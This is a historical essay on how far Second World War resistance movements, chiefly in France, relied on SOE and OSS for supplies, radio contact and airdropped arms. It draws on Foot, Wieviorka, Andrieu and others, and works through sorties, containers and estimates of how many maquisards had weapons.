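# How far wartime resistance movements depended on SOE and OSS for arms, money and radios

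## Resistance, its outside sponsors and what "dependence" means

During the Second World War, people in most of the countries that Germany, Italy and Japan occupied formed resistance movements. These underground groups printed newspapers, hid fugitives, gathered intelligence, wrecked machinery and, later, fought. Between 1940 and 1945 two Allied secret services, the British Special Operations Executive (SOE) and the American Office of Strategic Services (OSS), sent many of these groups weapons, cash, radios and trained people. Few historians doubt that this help mattered, but they disagree about how much resistance there would have been without it, partly because they use "dependence" to mean several different things.

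### What occupation took away

By the summer of 1940 the German army had beaten every force that opposed it on the western European mainland. Its advance also neutralised most British intelligence networks there, so SOE "started from scratch", as Bross (1967) put it in his review of *SOE in France*. People in Lille or Rotterdam who wanted to go on fighting no longer had an army to join at home. Keeping a gun was a crime. Censors read the post and controlled the press. Taxes went to the occupier or to officials who worked under him, so resistance movements had no public money to draw on.

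*Evaluating European Resistance Movements during WWII* (Seeger, 2021) lists non-cooperation, underground newspapers, slow work in war factories, espionage and help for airmen on the run as forms of resistance. People could at least begin all of these without supplies dropped by parachute.

*Revisiting the historiography of the Resistance* (Andrieu, 2022) reconstructs one such case. On 29 September 1941 a damaged British bomber came down in shallow water off Saint-Efflam in Brittany. The three airmen hid near the beach, and the pilot approached a girl of about fifteen. She fetched her sister, who spoke a little English, and later their mother brought food and hot tea. Over the next fortnight, helpers fed the men, moved them, found them false papers and got them to Nantes by train. These helpers included a widow with ten children, a physiotherapist with a driving permit, two farming households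 and a garage owner. The Germans caught the airmen in Nantes on 10 November, then traced the people who had helped them. A military tribunal convicted 28 people, of whom three were executed and seven died in concentration camps. One of those convicted, a priest, belonged to a network in touch with British intelligence, but most of the others had improvised. After the war the Allies recognised some 34,000 such helpers in France.

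Sabotage was harder to improvise. In 1940 Section D, a small British department that SOE later absorbed, left ten dumps of sabotage stores in northern France with two Frenchmen in charge of each. Nobody gave these men adequate orders or a way to get more supplies. Foot (1966), in *SOE in France*, the official British history, sums up the result as "no base, no achievement". The survivors ended up working on escape lines, the sort of resistance that the people of Saint-Efflam were doing anyway.

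### SOE and OSS

SOE grew out of Britain's search for a way to fight on without France. On 25 May 1940 the chiefs of staff told the War Cabinet that if France collapsed, Germany might still be defeated by economic pressure, bombing and "widespread revolt in her conquered territories". Hugh Dalton, the Minister of Economic Warfare, wanted a new body to organise the revolt. His models were Sinn Féin in Ireland, the Chinese guerrillas then fighting Japan and the Spanish irregulars of Wellington's day. He wrote that the people of the occupied countries "must themselves be the direct participants", but he also wanted his organisation to "control" them, and the tension between these aims was never fully resolved.

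Churchill gave Dalton the job on 16 July 1940, and the War Cabinet approved SOE's founding charter six days later. Churchill wanted SOE to foster a spirit of resistance and to build up a nucleus of trained men in each country who could help a later British landing. The first task soon passed largely to a separate propaganda service. SOE was separate from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), the older service that gathered intelligence abroad. By the end of September 1940 ministers had demoted subversion from a main way of beating Germany to a "strictly supplementary" one. Foot puts SOE's peak strength, in the summer of 1944, at just under 10,000 men and some 3,200 women, about the size of a weak division, for operations all over the world.

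The American service, OSS, started later than SOE and had a wider brief. In July 1941 President Roosevelt named William Donovan, a New York lawyer, Coordinator of Information. OSS replaced that office in 1942, and President Truman ordered OSS abolished in the autumn of 1945 (Chalou 1992, *The Secrets War*). AIM25's *Office of Strategic Services (OSS) and the United States State Department, 1942-1947*, an archive catalogue entry, describes OSS as the rough counterpart of SIS and SOE together. The special operations branch of OSS most resembled SOE.

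Two services arming the same people behind enemy lines could easily have got each other's agents killed. According to ARSOF History, which covers the history of US Army special operations forces, SOE and OSS agreed on 26 June 1942 to divide the world into regions and give one service primacy in each. SOE kept primacy in western Europe, where OSS could run special operations under SOE's general supervision while remaining nominally independent. (Foot dates the agreement to September, perhaps because the American Joint Chiefs approved it only on 26 August.) By 14 January 1944 the two services had combined their special operations headquarters in London, which was renamed Special Force Headquarters on 1 May.

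The Americans contributed goods to this arrangement, while the British contributed experience. In July 1943 the head of OSS special operations in London concluded that supplies were the greatest contribution his branch could make. Bross reckons that American stations packed twice as many containers for parachuting as British ones in the first nine months of 1944. He also complains that British policy was to keep Americans away from French and Scandinavian resistance groups as far as possible. Foot, writing from the British side, more or less concedes the effect when he says that American influence on policy towards France stayed small until the summer of 1944.

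### Four kinds of dependence

Asking whether a movement depended on SOE or OSS means asking what would have happened without their help. Four things might have been different.

| Dependence for | What it means | Test: had the supply stopped ... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Without the sponsor the movement would not have formed or survived | would the group have broken up, or never met? |
| Scale | The movement would have existed, but much smaller or mostly unarmed | would it have stayed small or without weapons? |
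| Timing | The movement could act at a given moment only if the sponsor supplied or signalled it | would it have missed the moment? |
| Direction | The sponsor could decide targets, leaders or politics by giving or withholding supplies | would the threat of stopping have changed what the group did? |

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Five friends in a French market town start a duplicated newssheet in the winter of 1940. By 1943 the group has forty members, and they also forge ration cards and hide young men who have fled forced labour in Germany. They own three shotguns. In the spring of 1944 an aircraft from England drops them four containers. In one of the standard loads that ARSOF History describes, four containers hold 20 Sten sub-machine-guns, 20 pistols, 208 grenades and 72 pounds of explosives, so every member now has a firearm.

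The group would have continued its newssheet and forging without the aircraft, so it does not depend on London for its existence. It does depend on London for scale, because 37 of its forty members would otherwise have no guns. Now suppose the group must cut the railway on the night the Allies land. It already has the explosives but does not know the date. Without a signal it would have to guess, and if it cut the railway a fortnight early, the Germans would have time to repair it. The group therefore depends on London for timing as well, even if it has all the supplies it needs. Timing mattered a great deal in practice, as Bross reports that resisters made 950 of 1,050 planned rail cuts on 5 June 1944, the eve of the Normandy landings.

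Dependence for direction is awkward to test because the test involves a threat. Say the forty would rather ambush the local collaborationist police than attack the railway, and London replies that it will make no more drops until the line is cut. They depend on London for direction if they give way, but not if they keep the Stens and ambush the police anyway, at least until their ammunition runs low, which would not take long at 300 rounds a gun.

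Actual movements fell on both sides of that line. Foot notes that communist groups in France were happy to take SOE's weapons and use them for purposes London might not approve. By his account, General de Gaulle's secret service in London would have had no weapons, and no means of sending its fighting men into France, without the SOE section that worked with it. SOE could also veto the orders that de Gaulle's staff gave to their agents, but it hardly ever did, and the section could achieve nothing without the Frenchmen whom de Gaulle's people supplied. De Gaulle's service therefore depended almost entirely on SOE for arms and transport, but SOE had only a weak hold over its aims because each side needed the other. Influence did not always depend on supplies. Foot describes British-sent organisers who came to lead thousands of French resisters "by force of character and example".

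### A sponsor is not an army

An outside sponsor is a state or service beyond the occupier's reach that supplies a resistance movement but does not itself liberate the country. An outside army drives the occupier out. In western Europe, Britain and the United States provided both, so it is easy to mistake what the infantry achieved for the effect of parachuted Sten guns.

In History News Network's *International Resistance in World War 2 Europe*, the French historian Olivier Wieviorka points to the Vercors, Mont-Mouchet and Saint-Marcel, where armed bands in the French countryside fought largely by themselves in 1944. All three battles, he writes, "ended in bloodbaths", whereas the rising in Paris succeeded largely because French and American regular troops arrived. The fighters in the Vercors did have outside support, including a mass daylight drop of supplies by Allied aircraft on 14 July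 1944. Foot blames the disaster there on faulty guerrilla tactics and thinks that the bands in Savoy and the Auvergne did far better, so the absence of an army may not be the whole explanation. But better tactics would have meant refusing to hold ground, and a movement that cannot hold ground cannot free a country by itself. Seeger concludes that, in Europe as a whole, only the full force of the Allied conventional armies brought liberation. Foot gives the resisters more credit, writing that "much of France liberated itself", though he adds that the regular Allied forces were taking up most of the German army's attention.

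Allied armies also affected resistance long before they landed, even where no supplies were dropped. According to Foot, the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 made France's position look less hopeless to the French, and after Germany declared war on the United States that December, they could count on an eventual Allied victory. A France without SOE but with the Red Army and the Americans in the war is very different from a France without any of them, and "without the Allies" can mean either case.

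### Wieviorka's claim and the case for home-grown resistance

Wieviorka's *The Resistance in Western Europe, 1940–1945* (2019), a comparative history of Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Italy, makes the strongest recent statement of dependence. It argues that national factors played a notable part in the birth of resistance, but that in its growth "the Anglo-Americans' role was clearly preeminent". On this view, resistance depended on the Allies for its scale. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's catalogue summary of Wieviorka's *A History of the Resistance in Western Europe, 1940-1945* goes further, stating that the "army of shadows" could never have risen without London and then Washington. That would mean resistance depended on them for its existence, which is hard to reconcile with the next sentence of the same entry, where the birth of resistance is credited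 to national factors.

Wieviorka himself is more careful. He wants historians to drop four oversimplifications, which Seeger quotes, including the ideas that the movements could develop effectively on their own and that all-powerful Allies "pulled the strings". He thus accepts that the movements needed the Allies to grow, but sees limits to how far the Allies directed them.

Wieviorka's evidence for growth also covers more than supplies. In his account, the British used three instruments together: propaganda, the secret services, and the recognition of governments in exile, which gave revolt some legitimacy. In 1941, Dutch protest against the persecution of the Jews and a strike by French miners showed that crowds would act and that the Germans would crush them quickly. The British then asked the general public only to work slowly and treat the occupier coldly, and encouraged organised units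 to do the rest. If Wieviorka is right, some of the growth he credits to the Allies came from the BBC and diplomacy, and cutting off the arms, money and radios would not have undone it.

Andrieu starts from the opposite view, that resistance was "essentially a bottom-up, grassroots process". She agrees with the historians François Marcot, Sébastien Albertelli, Julien Blanc and Laurent Douzou that the organised movements in France could not have survived without help from the general population. In her reading, Wieviorka treats resistance as the work of an isolated minority, partly because he chose to study only organised groups.

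The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Outside supply and local support can both have been indispensable, because a container dropped in a field was useless unless somebody hid it before morning. The two sides differ over whom to count. The Allied share of the growth is enormous if one counts only armed men, but much smaller if one includes helpers such as the physiotherapist and the two farms. Andrieu's broader picture of a "resisting society" is harder to test, and she admits that nobody has yet worked out what proportion of the French took part, or how often. The Saint-Efflam chain also does not show whether such people could have armed themselves.

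Foot writes of "spontaneous outbursts of national fury" in every German-occupied country, and describes SOE's business as finding them, encouraging the feeble ones, arming their members as they grew and steering the strong ones to the Allies' advantage. But he also says that without SOE's arms and explosives the French resistance could not have exerted "a tenth of its actual effort". That fraction is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he made it from London's files when the archives in Paris were virtually closed to him. Andrieu complains that historians across the field follow the organisations that survived and left papers. SOE and OSS left a great many, while the helpers of Saint-Efflam appear in a court verdict and a few airmen's reports. Estimates of dependence that start from the sponsors' files are therefore probably too high, though nobody can say by how much.

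## Radio contact, on which every other kind of supply rested

Somebody in London had to know that the forty people of the invented market town existed, what they needed and which field they would be standing in before an aircraft could drop them four containers. Most such information reached SOE in Morse, from one person with a transmitter in a suitcase. Colin Gubbins, who ran SOE's operations and later the whole service, called these operators "the most valuable link in the whole of our chain of operations". By Foot's count, SOE had over 150 of them in France by June 1944. In 1941, F section, which worked in France independently of de Gaulle, sent in about two dozen agents. Only four had transmitters, and two of those remained free for only a few days.

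### From a request to a drop

Suppose the forty have joined a circuit, SOE's word for a local network, usually built round an organiser, a courier and a wireless operator. The organiser picks a flat open field about half a mile across. He writes down where it is, what the group needs and a phrase for the BBC to broadcast when an aircraft is coming. The operator enciphers all this and transmits it at an agreed hour, when a station in the counties around London is listening on the right frequency. Clerks decipher the message and teleprint it to F section. SOE's air liaison staff then propose the field to the Air Ministry, which can refuse it. If the Ministry accepts, F section agrees the phrase with the operator and a packing station fills the containers.

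The group may then wait for weeks, because aircraft normally drop supplies only between the moon's first and last quarters. On the night the BBC's foreign programme broadcasts the phrase, the reception committee, the party that marks the ground and hides the load before daylight, goes to the field. Three members stand in a row along the wind with torches or bicycle lamps, and the leader holds a fourth light to one side, so that from the air the lights form a backwards L. When they hear an engine, they all point their lights at it and the leader flashes a prearranged Morse letter. If the crew can see the lights and the letter is right, they drop the load and leave.

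SOE had two devices that should have made supply drops easier. The S-phone was a short-range voice radio that let the leader on the ground talk to the aircraft, reliably up to about 25 miles away, and the Germans found it hard to intercept. The leader had to speak good, terse English, since few pilots spoke French. Eureka was a radio beacon that a bomber with the matching receiver could pick up from 70 miles away in good conditions. But it weighed nearly a hundredweight and was impossible to explain away to a policeman, and agents who wanted to get on with sabotage mostly didn't use it. The designers had hoped the two devices together would allow drops through cloud, but Foot found no case of SOE doing this in France.

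| Step | How the message travels | If the operator's set is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request and description of the field | Enciphered Morse | A courier can carry it, days or weeks late |
| London accepts the field and the phrase | Enciphered Morse | The committee does not know what to listen for |
| Notice that the aircraft is coming tonight | BBC broadcast | It still arrives |
| Guiding the aircraft to the field | Torches, S-phone or Eureka | It still works |
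| Warning that the police have found the field | Enciphered Morse | The aircraft comes anyway |

A circuit that lost its radio could therefore still collect a drop it had already arranged, but it could not easily arrange another or cancel one.

### The set and the hunt for it

The usual set in France, the B Mark II, combined a transmitter and receiver. It weighed thirty pounds and filled a suitcase about two feet long. It put out at most 20 watts, about what a dim light bulb uses, and needed seventy feet of aerial, well spread out. Small removable crystals fixed the frequency, and an operator needed at least two, one for day and one for night. An operator could hide a crystal in a rolled pair of pyjamas, but the set itself was very hard to disguise. When two men opened one operator's suitcase, he paid them a thousand francs each to keep quiet. Two German military policemen stopped another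 operator who had the set on her bicycle, but she charmed them both into making a date with her and they forgot to look inside the case.

The longer an operator transmitted, the more time the Germans had to locate the radio. At the average Morse speed of twelve words a minute, counting five letters as a word, a 600-letter message took ten minutes to send. Yvonne Cormeau, who worked for a circuit in Gascony, could send about twenty words a minute and would have finished in about six minutes.

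The blog Coldspur quotes an account of the German search in which a control station with more than 300 receivers watched over 30,000 frequencies for unregistered signals, then telephoned direction-finding centres in Brest, Augsburg and Nuremberg. The account lists 106 men and seven mobile direction-finders in the operation. Coldspur has found no other reference to a unit of the name given and considers the account vague about the method, so those figures may be unreliable. Each centre measures the direction of the signal, and the transmitter lies where the lines cross. At 600 kilometres, a one-degree error in a bearing puts the line about ten kilometres off, so the distant centres could identify a district but not a house.

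French operators learned early that a long transmission in a large town would probably bring a German direction-finding van to the door within thirty minutes. If the set ran off the mains, the Germans could switch off the current one sub-district at a time and note when the signal stopped. For the last stretch of the search, they might send a man on foot with a miniature receiver. An operator could use a rechargeable battery instead of the mains, if he had some way of charging it. He could also post lookouts, change crystals in the middle of a message or move to the country. Foot thinks the best protection was for the people who wrote the messages to keep them short.

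The usual figure for a radio operator's life expectancy in France, six weeks, seems to come from a warning that F section gave to volunteers rather than from a count of what happened to them. Georges Bloch parachuted in on the night of 6 September 1941 and sent his last message on 12 November, under ten weeks later. Cormeau worked for thirteen months and sent over 400 messages. For six of those months she broke all the rules by transmitting from a single house, in a hilltop village without running water where the Germans never thought of looking for an Englishwoman. Yolande Beekman also kept to one place, transmitting at the same hour on the same three days of the week, and the Germans found her set. London was partly to blame, because it could have introduced irregular timetables sooner. In September 1943 one of SOE's security staff wrote that detection of operators caused more casualties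 than infiltration by double agents, and that a new signals plan was removing the cause, though the plan took a long time to set up.

### Georges Bégué and the BBC

F section's first parachutist, Georges Bégué, was a wireless operator. He dropped into unoccupied France, north of Châteauroux, on the night of 5 May 1941 with nobody to meet him, and walked until dawn carrying his transmitter in a suitcase. On 9 May he radioed London the address of a chemist in Châteauroux who would take messages. Three more agents had parachuted in by 13 May. He also used the set to arrange F section's first supply drop. In the early hours of 13 June, at the fourth attempt, an aircraft dropped two containers near Limoges, holding sub-machine-guns, explosives, fighting knives and some limpet mines.

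By then the Germans were looking for Bégué. They had picked up his signal almost at once and begun to jam it within half a week, and the Vichy police were watching for strangers all round Châteauroux. To spend less time on the air, he proposed that the BBC announce whether and when an operation was coming, in sentences that only the people concerned would understand. Operators then no longer had to transmit on the day of a flight to learn whether it was on. Anyone could listen to the BBC, and direction-finders could not locate people who were only listening. The system took some months to run smoothly, but by the summer of 1944 the BBC was sending out scores of these messages on a fine moonlit evening. "Esculape n'aime pas le mouton" (Aesculapius does not like mutton) meant a drop that night near Chaumont.

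The phrases also let agents prove that they were in touch with London. An agent whom local people did not trust could invite them to make up a sentence, which the BBC would broadcast a few nights later. The BBC also added dummy messages to keep the number roughly constant, so that a busy night would not give anything away. Even so, the Germans claimed afterwards that they had known some of the phrases that called sabotage groups into action, and had learned from them on the evening of 5 June 1944 that a main landing was coming.

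On 24 October 1941 Bégué walked into a police trap at a house in Marseilles. Too many agents had been given the address, and direction-finding played no part in his capture.

### Poem codes, silk keys and security checks

Anyone with a receiver could take down an operator's Morse, so the secrecy of a message depended on its cipher. SOE's early agents memorised their cipher keys, often as a line of verse. If the line is Wordsworth's "I wandered lonely as a cloud", the operator might choose the words LONELY AS. (Real keys used more words, which the operator identified to London in a group of letters at the start of the message.) He numbers the letters of the key in alphabetical order and writes his message underneath in rows. In this example the message is SEND STEN GUNS TO MILL FRIDAY, with three letters deliberately wrong for reasons explained below.

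| L | O | N | E | L | Y | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| S | E | N | D | S | T | A | N |
| G | U | N | R | T | O | M | I |
| L | L | F | R | I | D | A | X |

Then he reads down the columns in the order of the numbers, which gives AMADR RSGLS TINNF EULNI XTOD. In practice he usually did all of this twice. A single slip in counting could make the message unreadable, and London employed a team to crack such messages by trial and error.

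An operator who used a line of verse as his cipher key had no cipher material to hide in his luggage, but anyone who learned the line could read every message he had sent with it. A codebreaker who worked out the words behind one message might find the poem in an anthology and read all the others. An interrogator could demand the line from a captured operator. Foot saw no evidence that the Germans broke these messages before they had got the line out of a prisoner, though he adds that he did not pursue ciphers in detail. The Nazi party's security service in Paris had no difficulty using the line once it had been obtained.

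By early 1944 SOE had a much better system, a pad of silk slips printed with random letters. The operator used each slip once and then burned it, and the only other copy was in England. One way to encode a message was to count A as 0 and Z as 25, add each letter of the message to the matching letter on the slip, and subtract 26 if the total was over 25. With the slip letters QWTB, SEND becomes IAGE. But if the slip had read BAVL, the same IAGE would have meant HALT. IAGE could stand for any four letters, depending on the slip, so a codebreaker without the right slip could not tell which message had been sent. Agents could not reveal a burned key even under torture, although they complained that silk burned badly.

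A German who captured a silk pad could still use its remaining slips. To detect this, SOE relied on the security check, a deliberate mistake agreed in advance, whose absence meant that the operator was in enemy hands. The Germans soon heard about it, so operators then took two checks, a bluff to confess under pressure and a true one to keep secret. In the example above, the bluff is a wrong seventh letter, which turns STEN into STAN. The true check replaces every twelfth letter with the one before it in the alphabet, so GUNS ends in R and FRIDAY in X. If the Germans capture the operator and he gives them only the bluff, London receives SEND STAN GUNS TO MILL FRIDAY. The clerk marks it "bluff check present, true check omitted", and F section should conclude that the operator has been captured.

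Actual messages were seldom so tidy. On 12 March 1944 a message from Harry Peulevé's set in the Corrèze, in south-central France, reported arrests in Rouen and told London not to send an agent called Clément. The deciphered text had "ARRESTES" for "arrested" and "POLIFE" for "police", and the clerk noted that both checks were missing. F section's officers could read such a message at a glance and act on it. They had got used to ignoring the checks, and Bégué, the section's signals officer, had himself worked for months in 1941 without bothering about his own. SOE could also compare an operator's Morse style with a recording made before he left England, but the Germans learned to imitate that too. On five occasions F section dropped agents straight to German reception committees in France, eighteen agents in all. SOE did worse in the Netherlands, where the Germans took over its radio link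 entirely.

### Was radio the scarcest input?

In 1941 a shortage of radios probably limited supply more than a shortage of aircraft did, at least for F section. Before August that year the RAF never had more than five aircraft in England for SOE's flights, but F section's four transmitters could hardly have kept even those busy. SIS also handled SOE's wireless traffic until June 1942.

Radio sets soon became much easier to replace than trained people who could avoid arrest. In the autumn of 1942 F section shipped a number of sets to the Riviera for a secret army that never materialised, and a later organiser found thirty there, ruined by damp. By the last year of the occupation the shortage had shifted to flights. SOE's requests sometimes exceeded the available flights by as many as a hundred a month, nearly all of them for France. In the first nine months of 1944 about a third of night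 flights failed to drop. Over the war as a whole, between half and two-thirds of such failures happened because the reception committee was not there when the aircraft was, and more radios would not have helped a committee stopped by a curfew patrol. If that proportion held in 1944, roughly a fifth of all night flights were wasted because the committee was absent.

Without radio, a message could go by post, by courier or through a neutral country's legation. The post was slow and censors read it. A courier could cross the Pyrenees, and one of SOE's better escape lines took 30 to 35 hours from Perpignan to Figueras, mostly on foot. But one agent who tried to bring information out through Spain in 1943 was in Spanish prisons from early March to late June, while his news went out of date. A neutral legation at Vichy took several days at best to pass on a message. That delay would not matter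 for the description of a field, which would still be there, but it would make a warning like Peulevé's useless.

Political work could stand the delay better. Yvon Morandat, one of de Gaulle's agents, parachuted in alone in November 1941 to approach Christian trade unionists near Lyons, and soon succeeded. People also kept resisting after they lost radio contact, and guerrillas in Malaya later survived for years without it. In Normandy, N. F. R. Burdeyron lost his operator to the French police a day or two after they landed in July 1941. He stayed on and persuaded some friends in an arms factory at Lisieux to do a little sabotage. He also spent two days watching a large German air base near Caen, but he could not attack it by himself, and London heard about it only because he happened to meet another agent in the street.

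The agent he ran into was Pierre de Vomécourt, whose own circuit, AUTOGIRO, relied on Bloch's transmitter. De Vomécourt gave Bloch far too much to send, and the Germans located him in Le Mans. After 12 November 1941 de Vomécourt had, by his own estimate, some 10,000 people ready to resist, but no quick way to request arms. He was too impatient to wait for another operator to parachute in. On Boxing Day he met Mathilde Carré in a café on the Champs-Élysées, and she said she could reach London through a Polish intelligence network. He gave her a message with catchwords that would prove to SOE it was his, and the reply contained catchwords that proved it came from SOE. But Carré had been living for about six weeks with a sergeant in the Abwehr, German military intelligence, who was reading everything that passed between de Vomécourt and SOE.

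## Airdropped arms and the growth of the French maquis

Even with a working radio, Pierre de Vomécourt could not have armed the 10,000 people he thought were ready at the end of 1941. SOE's flights brought France about a ton and a half of stores that year, including nine containers. From July to September 1944 they brought 6,248 tons. In between, the maquis, armed bands living in the French countryside, grew from almost nothing to tens of thousands of men. The arms deliveries don't explain this growth very well, because the maquis probably had about 50,000 members in the spring of 1944, but only 15 per cent of the stores had arrived by the end of March.

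### What the aircraft delivered

| Period | Successful sorties | Tons of stores | Containers (from Britain only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 22 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 1942 | 93 | 23 | 201 |
| January–March 1943 | 22 | 20 | 170 |
| April–June 1943 | 167 | 149 | 1,361 |
| July–September 1943 | 329 | 278 | 2,566 |
| October–December 1943 | 107 | 139 | 1,202 |
| January–March 1944 | 759 | 938 | 6,715 |
| April–June 1944 | 1,969 | 2,689 | 16,339 |
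| July–September 1944 | 4,030 | 6,248 | 45,355 |
| Total | 7,498 | 10,485.5 | 73,918 |

These are Foot's figures, with the RAF and American containers added together. He took them from tables that a Mrs Wollaston drew up from the air records just after the war. He offers them as a rough guide because the existing sets of figures all conflict. Some of the differences are small. Coldspur's *Bridgehead Revisited*, which draws on an Air Ministry report, gives 8,455 tons for France, while Foot's figures for flights from Britain add up to about 8,412. Boats brought very little until September 1944, when they landed 125 tons in the western ports.

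The early flights mainly carried people. In 1942 the 93 successful sorties delivered 155 agents and an average of a quarter of a ton of stores per sortie. Foot estimates that three-fifths of all the stores arrived after the battle of Normandy began on 6 June 1944. His estimate is probably a little low, since the last row of the table alone accounts for three-fifths and most of June falls in the row above.

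SOE had wanted to send far more arms, and much earlier. In May 1941 Gubbins calculated that a French secret army of 70 battalions would need 4,270 light machine-guns, 11,760 sub-machine-guns and 36,400 pistols, packed in 7,875 containers and delivered in 1,968 sorties. He drew up similar lists for Poland and Czechoslovakia. Officials who studied the plan decided that it would put an intolerable strain on the bomber force, for little benefit if the secret armies were to wait for an Allied landing anyway. Britain's total deliveries to France reached 7,875 containers only in the first three months of 1944.

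### How many guns for how many men?

Estimates of the maquis's size are rough. In the autumn of 1943 F. F. E. Yeo-Thomas, an SOE officer who had visited three or four bands, reported that Michel Brault was in touch with 18,000 men. Brault, a lawyer who ran a clandestine relief service for the larger maquis and had visited dozens of them, put the figure at 32,000. *The maquis*, a history page on the French government site Chemins de mémoire, suggests little more than 50,000 for the spring of 1944.

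The contents of SOE's containers offer one way to estimate how many of the maquis could have had a gun. SOE's packers were short of time, so they adopted standard loads. Load A, which had the most firearms, filled 12 containers and included 6 Bren light machine-guns, 36 rifles, 27 Stens and 5 pistols, or 74 firearms in all. By the end of March 1944, aircraft from Britain had dropped 12,224 containers. If all of them had been packed as Load A, France would have received about 1,019 such loads.

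Not all of what was dropped would still have been available when the maquis needed it. RF section, the part of SOE that worked with de Gaulle, assumed that 10 per cent of any month's deliveries would soon be in German hands, 10 per cent would go astray in transit and resisters would use up 20 per cent at once, leaving 60 per cent for later operations.

| Weapon | One Load A | 12,224 containers of Load A | 60 per cent of them |
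|---|---|---|---|
| Bren | 6 | 6,100 | 3,700 |
| Rifle | 36 | 36,700 | 22,000 |
| Sten | 27 | 27,500 | 16,500 |
| Pistol | 5 | 5,100 | 3,100 |
| All firearms | 74 | 75,400 | 45,200 |

(The last two columns are rounded, so they may not add up exactly.)

On these assumptions there were nine firearms for every ten maquisards. The real ratio must have been a good deal lower, because Load B held only 20 firearms and Load C held only ammunition, magazines and field dressings. Even with Load A, an aircraft that took 15 containers instead of 12 carried the same 74 firearms, with ammunition, explosives and dressings in the other three containers.

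Coldspur reproduces a list from the French war ministry's archives of what SOE dropped to French networks in the first half of 1943. It records 4,186 Stens and 2,135 pistols, with no rifles or Brens, in a period when France received 1,531 containers. That is about four firearms per container, compared with six in Load A. The list also includes over 16 tons of explosives and nearly 14,000 incendiaries, so much of the early cargo was for sabotage. For the whole war, SOE's in-house history records 90,776 Stens and 10,411 Brens sent to France. Coldspur says these totals seem high but finds them not unreasonable when compared with the growth in containers. If all 73,918 containers had been Load A, they would have held about 166,000 Stens and 37,000 Brens. If the loads before April 1944 fell short by the same proportions, the 16,500 Stens in the table would fall to about 9,000 and the 3,700 Brens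 to about 1,000. This report has no comparable total for rifles.

Some loads seem to have come close to Load A. In February 1944 Vichy's propaganda minister, Philippe Henriot, broadcast details of British drops, which the New Zealand newspaper Dominion printed in *Arms by Parachute* (1944). He said one drop of 18 boxes held 85 tommy-guns and 25 revolvers, again about six firearms per box. He wanted to frighten his listeners, so he may have inflated the numbers. He also mentioned 3,400 rounds of ammunition, only 40 for each tommy-gun, whereas Load A allowed 300 for each Sten.

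Some corrections would raise the figure of 45,200. The example leaves out packages, which travelled inside the aircraft, and flights from the Mediterranean, which had brought about 180 tons by the end of March 1944, against nearly 1,370 from Britain. RF section also deducted 20 per cent as used at once. That makes more sense for explosives than for rifles, which can be reused, and adding it back raises the figure to about 60,300. But the assumption that every container held Load A inflates the figure by more than these corrections would add, and the figure also includes arms that went to sabotage teams in towns instead of to the maquis. So 45,000 is a generous upper bound on what the maquis had from Britain.

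SOE's own estimate was higher still. By mid-May 1944 it believed that, at best, F section had armed about 75,000 men and RF section 50,000. Foot thinks German seizures of arms in 1943 probably cut the total by about a third, which would leave some 83,000 armed men, in towns as well as in the hills.

Ammunition was scarcer than guns. Brault thought that at the end of April 1944 barely 10,000 maquisards had enough for more than one day's fighting. Untrained men fire wildly, and the Sten was so inaccurate that it might take a whole magazine to hit somebody more than a few feet away. A day's ammunition might be enough to blow up a railway junction or hold up a column on the road, but after that the band needed another delivery.

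### Weather, bombers and Churchill

The number of successful sorties fell by two-thirds in the last quarter of 1943, mostly because November and December were stormy, and January was no better. That winter SOE and the other secret services shared 23 Halifax bombers for dropping supplies over all of northern and north-western Europe.

Many flights failed. According to Coldspur, the RAF attempted 79 sorties to France in the first quarter of 1943, of which 22 succeeded, and 342 in the second quarter, of which 165 succeeded. Coldspur argues that Foot made the effort look more effective than it was by listing only the successes, and raises the possibility that stores from the failed sorties were lost or fell to the Germans. Many of those aircraft probably brought their containers home, since the most common reason for a failed drop was that no reception committee had turned up. The failed sorties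 still used up some of the few moonlit nights available.

More aircraft would have helped, but the RAF wanted them for bombing Germany. On 19 January 1944 the British chiefs of staff considered two requests for more flights to France, one from SOE and one from de Gaulle's committee in Algiers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, did not want to weaken Bomber Command during its night offensive, and offered about sixty sorties a month by Stirlings from a transport group.

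The French then went to Churchill. Brault had come to England at the start of the year, and Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for SOE, took him to Downing Street to explain in practical detail what the maquis needed. Yeo-Thomas and Emmanuel d'Astier, a resistance leader who sat on de Gaulle's committee, also saw the Prime Minister. On 27 January Churchill met Portal, Selborne, d'Astier and others. D'Astier told them that resisters were killing two Germans for every man they lost, a claim nobody could verify, and that the maquis were in acute danger because they lacked arms. He also assured them that the weapons would not worsen French political rivalries.

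Churchill began to imagine a great guerrilla stronghold east of the Rhône. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he ruled at a meeting that since he was supplying Tito's partisans, he would now help south-east France become a second Yugoslavia. Bomber Command's main effort remained against Germany, but drops to the maquis now came first among its lesser tasks, ahead of SOE's other operations, attacks on secret-weapon sites and mine-laying at sea.

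Successful sorties rose sevenfold, from 107 in the last quarter of 1943 to 759 in the first quarter of 1944. Churchill deserves some of the credit, but bad weather prevented much flying in February despite his ruling, and the weather would have improved in March anyway. New American squadrons had also started work three weeks before the meeting.

The American airmen were known as the Carpetbaggers, after the code name of their operation. They flew black-painted B-24 bombers with the belly turret removed to leave a hole for parachutists. OSS asked for a squadron in May 1943 and, after much pressure from Donovan, got sixteen aircraft five months later. ARSOF History describes crews crossing Europe at under 2,000 feet and dropping their loads from 400 to 600 feet, at less than 130 miles an hour. That is close to a B-24's stalling speed, but it lets the parachutes open more gently. Only 28 of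 their 76 sorties succeeded in January and February 1944, compared with 44 of 72 in March.

Some of those flights went to other countries. Foot credits American aircraft from Britain with 52 successful sorties to France in those three months, about 7 per cent of the total. From July to September their share was a third, partly because ordinary American bombers had joined in.

OSS built a packing station called Area H, on an estate eighty miles north of London, to supply these flights. In August 1943 Washington had told its London office to plan for 100 agents, 35 Jedburgh teams (three-man parties who would join the maquis in uniform) and 100,000 resistance fighters. The office thought it should double the quantities because it expected heavy losses on the way. The resulting list ran to nearly 104,000 sub-machine-guns, 104,000 pistols and 793,000 grenades. Area H was finished around March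 1944. In July it had to fill 10,000 containers a month, and two shifts worked overtime, seven days a week. It packed 50,162 containers that year.

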